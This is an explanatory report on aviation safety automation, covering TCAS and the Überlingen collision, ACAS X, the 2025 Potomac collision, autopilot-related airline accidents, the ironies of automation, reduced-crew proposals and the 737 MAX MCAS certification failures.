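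About 43 seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction, but the controller, who could not see TCAS instructions on his display, repeated his own, and the crew kept descending. The 757's crew also descended, as TCAS required. The aircraft collided near Überlingen at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

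The BFU found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had gone against TCAS. It also found that the international and national rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The rules now explicitly require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change either aircraft's path.

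TCAS failed to prevent the collision and also contributed to it. Without it, the 757 would probably have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the descending Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below. Coordinated instructions are safe when both crews follow them and fairly safe when one crew does nothing, but they are dangerous when one crew does the opposite of its instruction, because both aircraft then climb or both descend.

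Designers had foreseen part of this problem, and version 7.0, which both aircraft at Überlingen carried, could reverse an instruction that was not working. The Japanese aircraft had version 6.04a, which could not reverse an instruction when both aircraft had TCAS. But version 7.0 did not reverse if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, as happens when both descend from the same level at similar rates. European engineers had proposed a correction before the Überlingen collision.

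Version 7.1 checks whether each aircraft is moving as instructed. If one is not, it reverses the instruction for the crew that is complying, provided that at least 10 seconds have passed since the first instruction and at least 4 remain. At Überlingen the first instruction came about 36 seconds before impact, so version 7.1 would have had about 22 seconds in which it could change the 757's instruction to a climb.

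In the five years after Überlingen, EUROCONTROL counted eight more cases of the flaw in European airspace. RTCA published the standard for version 7.1 in June 2008. In March 2010 EASA proposed making it compulsory, according to its *Introduction of ACAS II software version 7.1* (2010). The resulting European regulation applied to new aircraft from March 2012 and to the rest from 1 December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. ICAO's worldwide requirement took effect in 2017. In 2025 the United States still allowed older versions, although aircraft flying between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where the vertical spacing is tighter, needed at least version 7.0.

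By comparison, airlines changed most of the affected A320s in a weekend because they could go back to earlier software and Airbus controlled the design. No older version of TCAS had the better reversal logic, and the new one had to work with every other version. Four American companies make TCAS units, all using the same logic from a shared standard, so nobody could correct the flaw alone. But much of the delay came after the standard existed, when regulators still had to write the rule and then gave airlines years to comply.

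### How much protection TCAS gives

EUROCONTROL measures the benefit with a risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. The risk with the system includes collisions that the system itself causes. The ratio for version 7.1's logic is 4.9 per cent, so it cuts the risk by a factor of about 20. EUROCONTROL stresses that this is a theoretical figure from models rather than real traffic. Mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare to measure the benefit directly.

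The figure also covers only the logic, and pilots often don't follow its instructions correctly. EUROCONTROL used radar recordings to check how crews in Europe responded to initial resolution advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds and required a change. Eight seconds after the advisory, 55 per cent of crews were following it correctly, and after 12 seconds 54 per cent were. The others responded too weakly or not at all, overdid the manoeuvre, or went the wrong way.

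As a rough calculation, if the 55 per cent got the full benefit and the rest got none, the remaining risk would be 0.55 × 4.9 + 45, or about 48 per cent, so TCAS would only halve the risk. The real figure is probably lower, because a weak or excessive manoeuvre still moves the aircraft apart, although one in the wrong direction can increase the risk. In about 80 per cent of encounters only one aircraft receives an instruction, so the other crew has little chance to compensate.

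One likely reason for the poor response is that most instructions turn out to be unnecessary. In more than two-thirds of European cases, when the instruction sounded, the aircraft still had the spacing that controllers must maintain. Pilots are still supposed to obey every instruction, because they cannot tell from the cockpit which ones are unnecessary. Some Airbus aircraft now let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, which removes the delay while pilots react.

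### ACAS X: tables instead of rules

In 2009 the FAA began funding ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) to replace TCAS. TCAS compares measurements with thresholds that engineers chose and adjusted over the years. With ACAS X, engineers specify how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best action for every situation in advance.

The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process. A state describes an encounter at one moment by the time to closest approach, the height difference, the two vertical speeds and the instruction already in force. For each possible action, a probabilistic model gives the chances of the states that could follow a second later. Designers assign a very large cost to a collision and smaller ones to alerts, reversals and other disruption. The computer then solves

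J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

where J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′. The method, dynamic programming, starts at the moment of closest approach, when the outcome is known, and works backwards one step at a time.

As an invented example, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and a climb instruction carries a penalty of 10. In one state, if the system waits another second and then takes the best available actions, the chance of a collision is 1 in 2,000. Waiting has an expected penalty of 5, which is less than 10, so the best action is to stay silent. In a more dangerous state the chance is 1 in 200, and waiting has an expected penalty of 50. A climb instruction that reduces the chance to 1 in 10,000 has an expected penalty of 10 + 1 =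 11, so the table entry for that state is "climb".

The aircraft carries the finished table and looks up the answer once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, the system estimates a range of likely positions and speeds instead of a single one. It does not learn in flight, and the same inputs always give the same answer. Human judgement remains in the choice of costs and in the traffic model, and the table is only as good as both of them. (For a drone version, ACAS Xu, researchers have tried replacing the large tables with neural networks.)

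The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes testing a revised version of ACAS Xa, the airliner variant, in simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. That is ten times the 3 billion hours needed to support a one-in-a-billion claim, but the encounters came from a model of European traffic, so the tests would not include any unusual situation missing from the model.

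The first standard for ACAS Xa appeared in 2018. The system became internationally accepted for large airliners on 3 November 2022, under ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, and Europe approved it in March 2025. A month later, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, because some components still needed regulatory approval and manufacturers had not said clearly when units would be available. Its designers applied two of the lessons from TCAS's history by tuning ACAS Xa to reverse its instructions in the situation seen at Überlingen and adding an alert for a transponder that drops to standby, as happened in Brazil. ACAS Xa also keeps TCAS's suppression of instructions close to the ground.

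### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three in the helicopter. The jet was about to land, and its TCAS could only warn of traffic because the system gives no avoidance instructions to an aircraft descending below about 900 feet. According to UA.News's *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026), the system worked properly within that limit.

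The limit makes sense because a descend instruction near the ground could cause a crash, and aircraft near an airport routinely fly close together. It also reduces unnecessary alerts. Version 6.04, in 1992, raised the height at which advisories begin for that reason. As a result, TCAS offers the least help around airports, where traffic is densest.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blames the accident on systemic failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management, rather than mainly on a failure of TCAS. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) also criticises the design of the helicopter routes, the heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the controllers' workload. It lists gaps in the collision-avoidance technology on both aircraft among the safety issues,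 and makes 50 recommendations.

One remedy is ADS-B, in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions. American rules already require aircraft to transmit this data (ADS-B Out) in much controlled airspace, but not to receive it (ADS-B In), which shows crews the traffic around them. In the NTSB's modelling, an alert system using ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026) quotes the pilots' union president as saying the crew actually had 19 seconds' warning.

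Another option is to equip the helicopter. The board simulated the accident type with the Black Hawk carrying ACAS Xr, a helicopter version of the collision avoidance system that was still in development. NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports that this cut the risk of a near collision by more than half without changing the height at which the airliner's TCAS stops sounding alerts.

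Congress has struggled to turn these findings into a requirement. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in late 2025, which would require ADS-B In on aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out. It failed in the House by one vote in February 2026, days after the Pentagon withdrew its support over cost and security risks, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. In April the House passed the ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10. The NTSB had objected to an early draft but accepted the amended bill. Victims' families still opposed it, arguing that the collision-prevention technology it relied on was not ready for the market and that airlines would soon ask for waivers.

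On 17 November 2026, lawmakers from both chambers announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft, including airliners, wherever ADS-B Out is already mandatory. Congress still had to pass it, and *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the provisions for military aircraft were still under negotiation. Both earlier bills set a deadline of 31 December 2031, nearly seven years after the collision.

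## What did accidents reveal about pilots working with autopilots?

TCAS gives pilots an instruction to carry out, whereas an autopilot flies the aircraft itself, and the pilots have to notice when it does something they did not intend. Six airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 each showed a different way this can go wrong. In all six, the aircraft could still fly safely when the trouble began.

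### From gyroscopes to flight computers

In June 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew a Curtiss flying boat along the Seine near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic stood on the wing. Sperry's autopilot sensed the aircraft's movements with gyroscopes, spinning wheels that resist tilting, and moved the control surfaces to level it. In 1933 a Sperry autopilot helped Wiley Post fly around the world alone in under eight days. In 1947 a US Air Force transport crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, including the takeoff and landing.

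Flight management systems reached airliners such as the Boeing 767 in the early 1980s. The crew types in a route, and the computer directs both the autopilot and the autothrottle, which sets engine power. The pilots' job became choosing modes and checking that the equipment did what they expected. In the same period, new airliners were designed to fly without the third crew member, the flight engineer.

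| Flight | Aircraft | Deaths | What went wrong between crew and automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern 401, 1972 | L-1011 | 101 of 176 | Altitude hold dropped out unnoticed |
| Air Inter 148, 1992 | A320 | 87 of 96 | Descent probably set in the wrong mode |
| China Airlines 140, 1994 | A300 | 264 of 271 | Pilot and autopilot worked against each other |
| Turkish Airlines 1951, 2009 | Boeing 737 | 9 of 135 | Autothrottle relied on one faulty sensor |
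| Air France 447, 2009 | A330 | 228 of 228 | Autopilot disconnected and surprised the crew |
| Asiana 214, 2013 | Boeing 777 | 3 of 307 | Autothrottle had stopped controlling speed |

### Altitude hold drops out: Eastern 401

On 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew approaching Miami could not tell whether the nose wheel had locked down, because a green light did not come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet over the Everglades, and the captain ordered the autopilot on. The two pilots tried to free the jammed light fitting while the flight engineer went below to look at the wheel.

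According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the autopilot never disconnected. A push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control column, depending on which of two computers was in use, switched off altitude hold but left the autopilot in its basic mode. In that mode it kept the nose at a steady angle and responded to light pressure on the column. The engagement lever stayed where it was, and the only signs of the change were a light going out and a label disappearing. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the column 288 seconds before the crash, as he turned to speak to the engineer. The pilots also reduced power, apparently without checking their height.

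The Eastern crew believed the autopilot was still holding 2,000 feet. A half-second chime sounded as they passed 1,750 feet, but nobody mentioned it. A flashing light should have continued after the chime, but Eastern's version of the aircraft suppressed it below 2,500 feet. A controller saw 900 feet on his radar, knew that such readings were often briefly wrong, and asked only how things were coming along.

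The NTSB blamed the crew for not watching the instruments. It also wrote that pilots had come to depend on the autopilot more than its designers and certifiers had anticipated. Eastern had banned flying in the basic mode, which the NTSB thought might have left crews unfamiliar with that mode. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011* says the accident helped bring about crew resource management, which is training in dividing tasks and speaking up. United Airlines adopted the training in 1981, after a NASA workshop, and the FAA later made it compulsory.

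### Pilot against autopilot: Nagoya

On 26 April 1994 the first officer of a China Airlines A300 was landing by hand at Nagoya. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which selects the mode for abandoning a landing. The engines gained power and the aircraft rose above its path. The captain told him to cancel the mode and get back down. The first officer pushed the column forward and then engaged the autopilot, which commanded a climb because it was still in go-around mode.

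The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to a tailplane about three times their size. The autopilot adjusts the tailplane. For about 30 seconds the first officer pushed the elevators nose-down while the autopilot moved the tailplane to its nose-up limit. The two movements roughly cancelled out, which hid the problem. The pilots' electric trim switches do not work while the autopilot is engaged, and neither does the sound that warns of tailplane movement.

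When the speed fell, the stall protection added full power, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over, found he could not hold the nose down, and tried to go around. The nose rose to about 53 degrees and the aircraft stalled.

In most modes, a push of 33 pounds would have disconnected the autopilot. Airbus had excluded the landing and go-around modes, in which a pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators but the autopilot would keep moving the tailplane. The manual described this override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot, and warned that using it could put the aircraft badly out of trim.

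The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* lists three earlier cases, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the 1991 case, near Moscow, an A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees, slowed to 30 knots, and climbed and stalled four times before the crew recovered. In June 1993 Airbus issued a software change that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard on the controls in go-around mode. Airbus recommended the change but did not require it, and China Airlines delayed installing it until the computers next needed repair. The French authorities made it compulsory four months after the crash.

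The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) lists twelve factors, including the crew's decisions, the unclear manual and the lack of a direct warning. The commission asked the French authorities to review the design with Airbus, arguing that routine training can only partly prepare people to understand complicated equipment under stress.

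### The wrong mode: Air Inter 148 and Asiana 214

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was descending towards Strasbourg on an approach that called for an angle of 3.3 degrees. Pilots used the same knob and display window to set the descent in either degrees or feet per minute, and switched between the two with a button. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", leaving off the last two zeros.

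The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800, and hit a mountain roughly 45 seconds later. The investigators thought it highly probable that the crew had confused the modes, but could not prove it and did not entirely rule out a fault in the control unit. The active mode appeared beside the number and on each pilot's main display. The two pilots had never flown together, spoke little, and were both concentrating on lining up with the runway.

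Within a month, the French authorities warned airlines about confusing the two modes (Commission of Investigation, *Recommendations Concerning the Crew*, 2022). According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the displays now show all four digits, so the same setting reads "-3300".

The Asiana crew chose an autopilot mode deliberately but did not understand its consequences. On 6 July 2013, their 777 was too high on a visual approach to San Francisco. SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* describes how the pilot flying selected a mode that makes the aircraft climb or descend to a preset altitude. That altitude was above them, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, where it leaves the levers in place and does not control the speed.

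The Asiana pilot expected the 777's autothrottle to maintain the speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that it had stopped doing so. The autothrottle returns to controlling speed when the autopilot and both pilots' flight directors (the guidance bars on their displays) are off. NTSB investigators found no mention of this function in Boeing's crew manuals. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching the directors off and on again, which could have restored speed control by accident, but on this flight the two were never off together.

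The other pilot called out the speed at 90 feet and added power, too late to keep the tail from hitting the seawall. The NTSB put the crew's handling of the approach first among the causes. It listed as a contributing factor the complexity of the systems, which both Boeing and Asiana had described poorly. Its recommendations to the airline included stricter callouts whenever a pilot changes a setting.

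### One faulty altimeter: Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines 737 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter began to show a height of minus 8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle, which took its height from that altimeter, pulled the engines back to idle as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The right-hand autopilot used the other altimeter, which worked, and continued to follow the glide slope, raising the nose as the speed fell.

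Three pilots were in the cockpit because the first officer was gaining experience under supervision. The aircraft had joined the glide slope from above, so the crew expected idle power for a while. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, classed the event as an automation surprise and traced it to "buggy mental models", or mistaken beliefs about how the equipment works. The crew had reason to think that flying with the right-hand autopilot protected them from a fault on the left. Their manuals and training had not taught them that the autothrottle still depended on the left altimeter.

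The autothrottle's display showed the landing mode, but nobody reacted until the stall warning. Lacagnina (2010) describes the three crew members' roles in *Automation at Odds* and calls their response uncoordinated in a later summary. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle moved them back to idle as the captain was taking over, and full power came too late.

A week after the crash, the Dutch Safety Board (2009) warned Boeing and asked it to consider extending an existing rule to radio altimeter failures in flight. The rule forbade using the linked autopilot and autothrottle for landing if a radio altimeter had failed before departure. The 737 carried two radio altimeters, but the autothrottle acted on one without checking it against the other. MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, later had the same weakness.

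### A sudden handover: Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode without stall protection. The two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand.

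One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The crew never connected the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for them, according to the BEA's *Final Report* (2012). AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. The warning then stopped because the computers treated the very low measured speeds as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

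The aircraft had already stalled when the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. It hit the sea less than three minutes later. Flying reported that the BEA described the pilots as "completely surprised" and concluded that they had lost all cognitive control of the situation.

Airspeed readings were lost for about a minute at most. Pitot icing was a known problem, but EASA had decided not to make replacing the probes mandatory. Airbus and Air France had begun replacing them two days before the accident, and EASA required replacements later in 2009. The BEA recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude, including approaches to a stall.

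### Bainbridge and mode awareness

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing mainly on factories and process plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers could not automate. The remaining work is mostly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

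People are poorly suited both to monitoring an automated system and to taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Skills fade without use, yet an operator who takes over probably needs more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong. The operator also needs time to understand what is happening. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest spending on training.

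Air France 447 fits her argument closely. The pilots had no time to work out what was happening and little practice in the flying they suddenly had to do. Eastern 401 fits less well. The crew lost track of their height within five minutes, much too soon for fatigue from watching a dull display to set in, and they were busy with something else. Nagoya has more to do with a designer's assumption that pilots would not fight an engaged autopilot for long.

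Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested directly whether pilots' skills fade by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with progressively less automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, planning the next steps and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that practising how to think through a failure would help more than practising steering. The sample was small, though, and the pilots knew they were being tested.

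Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied what pilots know about their equipment, including mode awareness, which means knowing what mode a system is in and what it will do next. In a simulator experiment published in 1994, 20 experienced 737 pilots managed routine tasks well, but unusual situations under time pressure exposed gaps in many pilots' understanding. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they argued that the problem had grown because modern systems change mode without a direct command, for example when the plane reaches a preset altitude or another system changes.

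The crew of Asiana 214 did not notice that the autothrottle had switched to HOLD, and the crew of Eastern 401 did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude. If the investigators were right, Air Inter 148 involved an older kind of mistake, in which one control has two functions. Turkish 1951 suggests that clearer mode labels would not always help, since the display showed the correct mode and three pilots missed it. Mode awareness explains less about Air France 447, where the crew knew that the autopilot had disconnected but did not recognise the stall.

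### The FAA's studies and the rules that followed

After Nagoya, the FAA set up a team with European regulators and academics to examine the causes behind what was labelled "flight crew error". Its 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, drew on accidents, incident reports and discussions with manufacturers, airlines and pilots. It found weaknesses in how crews understood automation and kept track of the aircraft's situation, and made 51 recommendations. Most of the evidence came from cases that had gone wrong, so the team could not measure how common the problems were.

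In *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a joint working group of regulators and industry examined 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 voluntary reports from pilots and records from observers in the cockpit on more than 9,000 ordinary flights. The group found that crews still selected wrong modes, misunderstood the systems and relied on them too much, and that hand-flying errors were common in the accidents. The records of ordinary flights also showed, as accident reports could not, that pilots frequently dealt with equipment faults and unexpected situations before they became dangerous, and that the industry depended on their doing so.

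The rules changed slowly. In 2006 the FAA revised its autopilot rule, section 25.1329. Under the revision, an autopilot must not create a hazard when a pilot overpowers it, each pilot must get a distinct warning when it disconnects, and the system must protect against flying too fast or too slowly. In 2013 the FAA added section 25.1302, which requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and to let crews detect and correct their own mistakes. Europe had adopted a similar requirement several years earlier. These rules mainly affect new designs, and the 777 was certified in 1995, so the Asiana aircraft did not have to meet them.

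Training changes could reach every crew. Airlines had taught pilots to recover from an approaching stall by adding power and losing as little height as possible. The FAA now teaches them to disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle and lower the nose before adding power, because full power can push the nose up, as it did at Nagoya. Since 2019, pilots at US airlines have also had to practise full stalls in simulators. Earlier training usually stopped at the stall warning.

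### Rare accidents and the ones that never happened

Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, criticised the Asiana crew's reliance on systems they did not fully understand, but also said that "Automation has made aviation safer" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014). On this view, the harm from the six accidents is small compared with the harm automation has prevented. Crashes that autopilots prevent leave no record, unlike those caused by confusion, which are reported at length.

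Ground proximity warnings, which sound when an aircraft is about to hit terrain, offer one of the few before-and-after comparisons. The United States began to require them in 1975. In the five years before that, its airlines averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which an airworthy aircraft flew into the ground. In the fifteen years after, there were about eight, or one every two years. Other changes probably helped, including adjustments to air traffic procedures. French tests had found so many false alarms that France did not make the system compulsory, and the Air Inter A320 did not have it. Because these warnings leave the pilots flying, the fall in accidents does not show that automating more of the flying has the same effect.

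Both views could be right, since automation may prevent many accidents while causing a few of a new kind. Comparing older and newer airliners does not show how large each effect is, because engines, training and air traffic control also improved. Flight recorders and cockpit observers could provide better evidence by showing how often crews on ordinary flights lose track of which mode the automation is in, how often they notice, and how often automation corrects a crew's mistake. Simulator trials could also randomly assign crews different amounts of automation, then give them all the same unexpected failure. If crews with more automation did better overall but worse after the failure, researchers would need to find out how often such failures occur.

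### Flying with fewer pilots

That question matters for proposals to put fewer pilots in the cockpit. Under extended minimum-crew operations, an airliner would carry two pilots, but one could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. This could let airlines use two pilots on long flights that now need three or four. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus had worked on the idea for the A350, with Cathay Pacific involved. Single-pilot operations would go further, with one pilot for the whole flight.

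EASA commissioned research on both from a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The group reported in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as today's two-pilot flights. The unresolved problems included detecting that the only pilot at the controls has fallen asleep or become ill, the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken, the loss of cross-checking, and how the lone pilot would go to the toilet. Single-pilot operations for a whole flight would face the same problems, with no second pilot on board to wake.

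Extra people did not save the flights described here. Eastern 401 had three crew members and a maintenance specialist working on one light, and Turkish 1951 and Asiana 214 each had three pilots in the cockpit. Supporters of the new proposal could cite these flights, but a list of accidents leaves out every flight on which the second pilot caught the mistake, and the 2013 working group's observers found that such corrections happen often. On Air France 447, the captain needed about a minute and a half to get back to the cockpit. In a similar emergency under the proposal, the pilot left at the controls would have nobody to consult until a colleague woke up and arrived.

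## Why did certification miss the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX?

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, false readings from one sensor led an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had considered an unwanted push of this kind in its safety analysis, but assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. The crews of Eastern 401 and the A300 at Nagoya had taken far longer to understand what their automation was doing.

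### What MCAS did

The MAX is a version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967, with larger engines mounted in a different position. The new engines made the nose rise too easily in some tight, high-speed turns, which put the aircraft at risk of failing the FAA's handling rules. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which made the control column feel heavier by moving the tailplane. With a faulty sensor, it worked like this:

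1. The flight control computer reads the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. If the reading is too high while a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up, the computer turns the tailplane nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second.
3. It stops after at most 2.5 degrees, or when a pilot uses the electric trim switches on the control column.
4. If the reading is still too high five seconds after the pilot releases the switches, the computer starts again.

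The cycle continues until the pilots use two cutout switches, which disconnect the tailplane's electric motor.

### How the design became dangerous

After the second crash, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. Their findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

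MCAS originally worked only at high speed, where it could move the tailplane by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees because the tail has less effect when the aircraft is slow. The safety assessment still described the earlier version. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to update the assessment. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the tailplane's position each time.

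The assumed four-second reaction time came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more before starting to correct it. In four seconds MCAS moves the tailplane about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. In ten seconds it reaches the full 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the guidance, whose three-second figure dates to at least 1968. Test pilots also know which fault is coming. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

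The assumption about how quickly pilots would react also allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. Boeing had graded an unwanted activation as no worse than hazardous, so the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. Boeing recognised in its own analysis that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react.

The limit for a hazardous condition was one in 10 million hours. To meet it, Boeing's engineers multiplied the chance of the fault by 1 in 1,000, their figure for how often the aircraft would be in the part of its flight envelope where the fault was hazardous. A fault that happened once in 10,000 hours would therefore pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and that using it this way was not standard practice. In both accidents, the false readings triggered MCAS soon after takeoff,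 in an ordinary climb.

Boeing also analysed combinations of failures, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave false readings. That case was already catastrophic, so engineers did not revisit the analysis when they added MCAS, and they never separately examined the effects of false readings from one sensor. In the accidents, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off a continuous stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree, so the tailplane's movement was harder to notice.

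### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The day before the first crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On its next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention the tailplane's movement or the switches.

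On 29 October 2018 a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, operating as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. Bellamy (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators made 89 findings and did not attribute the crash to any one cause. They cited the misaligned sensor, gaps in pilot reporting and training, and poor oversight of the design. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists reliance on a single sensor as one of nine contributing factors. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reports that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if MCAS malfunctioned.

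On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew used the cutout switches but could not turn the tailplane back with the manual wheel. They restored the electrical power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. The force needed to turn the wheel rises with speed and how far the tailplane is out of position. The engineering simulator that Boeing showed the review team did not reproduce this force.

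The crashes suggest a design problem, although some commentators blamed the crews. MCAS is known to have acted on false readings on three flights, and only one crew recovered, with help from a third pilot. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016, but both pilots on the flight that crashed had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500, although his first officer had only 207.

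### Why the fleet kept flying

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway tailplane, which includes using the cutout switches. The directive did not mention MCAS, and Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later. In December an FAA risk analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying because it expected the procedure to control the risk while Boeing rewrote the software.

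The Joint Authorities Technical Review used an earlier case to illustrate that a written procedure was weak protection. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the cabin altitude horn sounded. An FAA inspector later rode with a crew who heard the horn and did not put on their masks. The review team suggested that, after a fatal accident, the FAA should accept only 10 to 25 per cent of the risk it normally tolerates while a manufacturer works on a repair.

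Two crashes were far more than the standard allows. About 390 MAX aircraft were in service by March 2019. Even if all of them had flown 3,000 hours a year since the first entered service in May 2017, the rate would be about one crash per million hours, roughly 1,000 times the limit for a single catastrophic condition.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and kept it grounded until November 2020. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot move the tailplane further than a pilot can counter with the control column. Boeing also changed its manuals and training. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) quotes Boeing's statement that the software changes would stop such conditions "from ever happening again".

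### How the changed-product rule works

The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of a 1967 design. When a manufacturer modifies a certified design, it can usually apply to amend the existing certificate instead of seeking a new one. The changed-product rule, section 21.101, requires the changed parts, and the parts the change affects, to meet the latest regulations. The rest of the design can stay under older regulations. A manufacturer can also ask for an exception if meeting the latest regulation would be impractical or add little safety.

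The rule makes sense where past experience still applies, and manufacturers keep designs stable partly for that reason. But it did not lead anyone to reassess the angle-of-attack sensors, because Boeing had not changed them since the previous model, the 737 NG, and MCAS did not affect how they worked. The sensors were as reliable as before, but their failure could now do much more harm. A false reading mainly caused misleading warnings on the NG, but on the MAX it could also move the tailplane. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover parts that affect a change.

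The rule also let Boeing keep an older cockpit alerting system. Most airliner types certified since 1982 have a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing argued that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA agreed. Such a system might have reduced the confusion on both accident flights.

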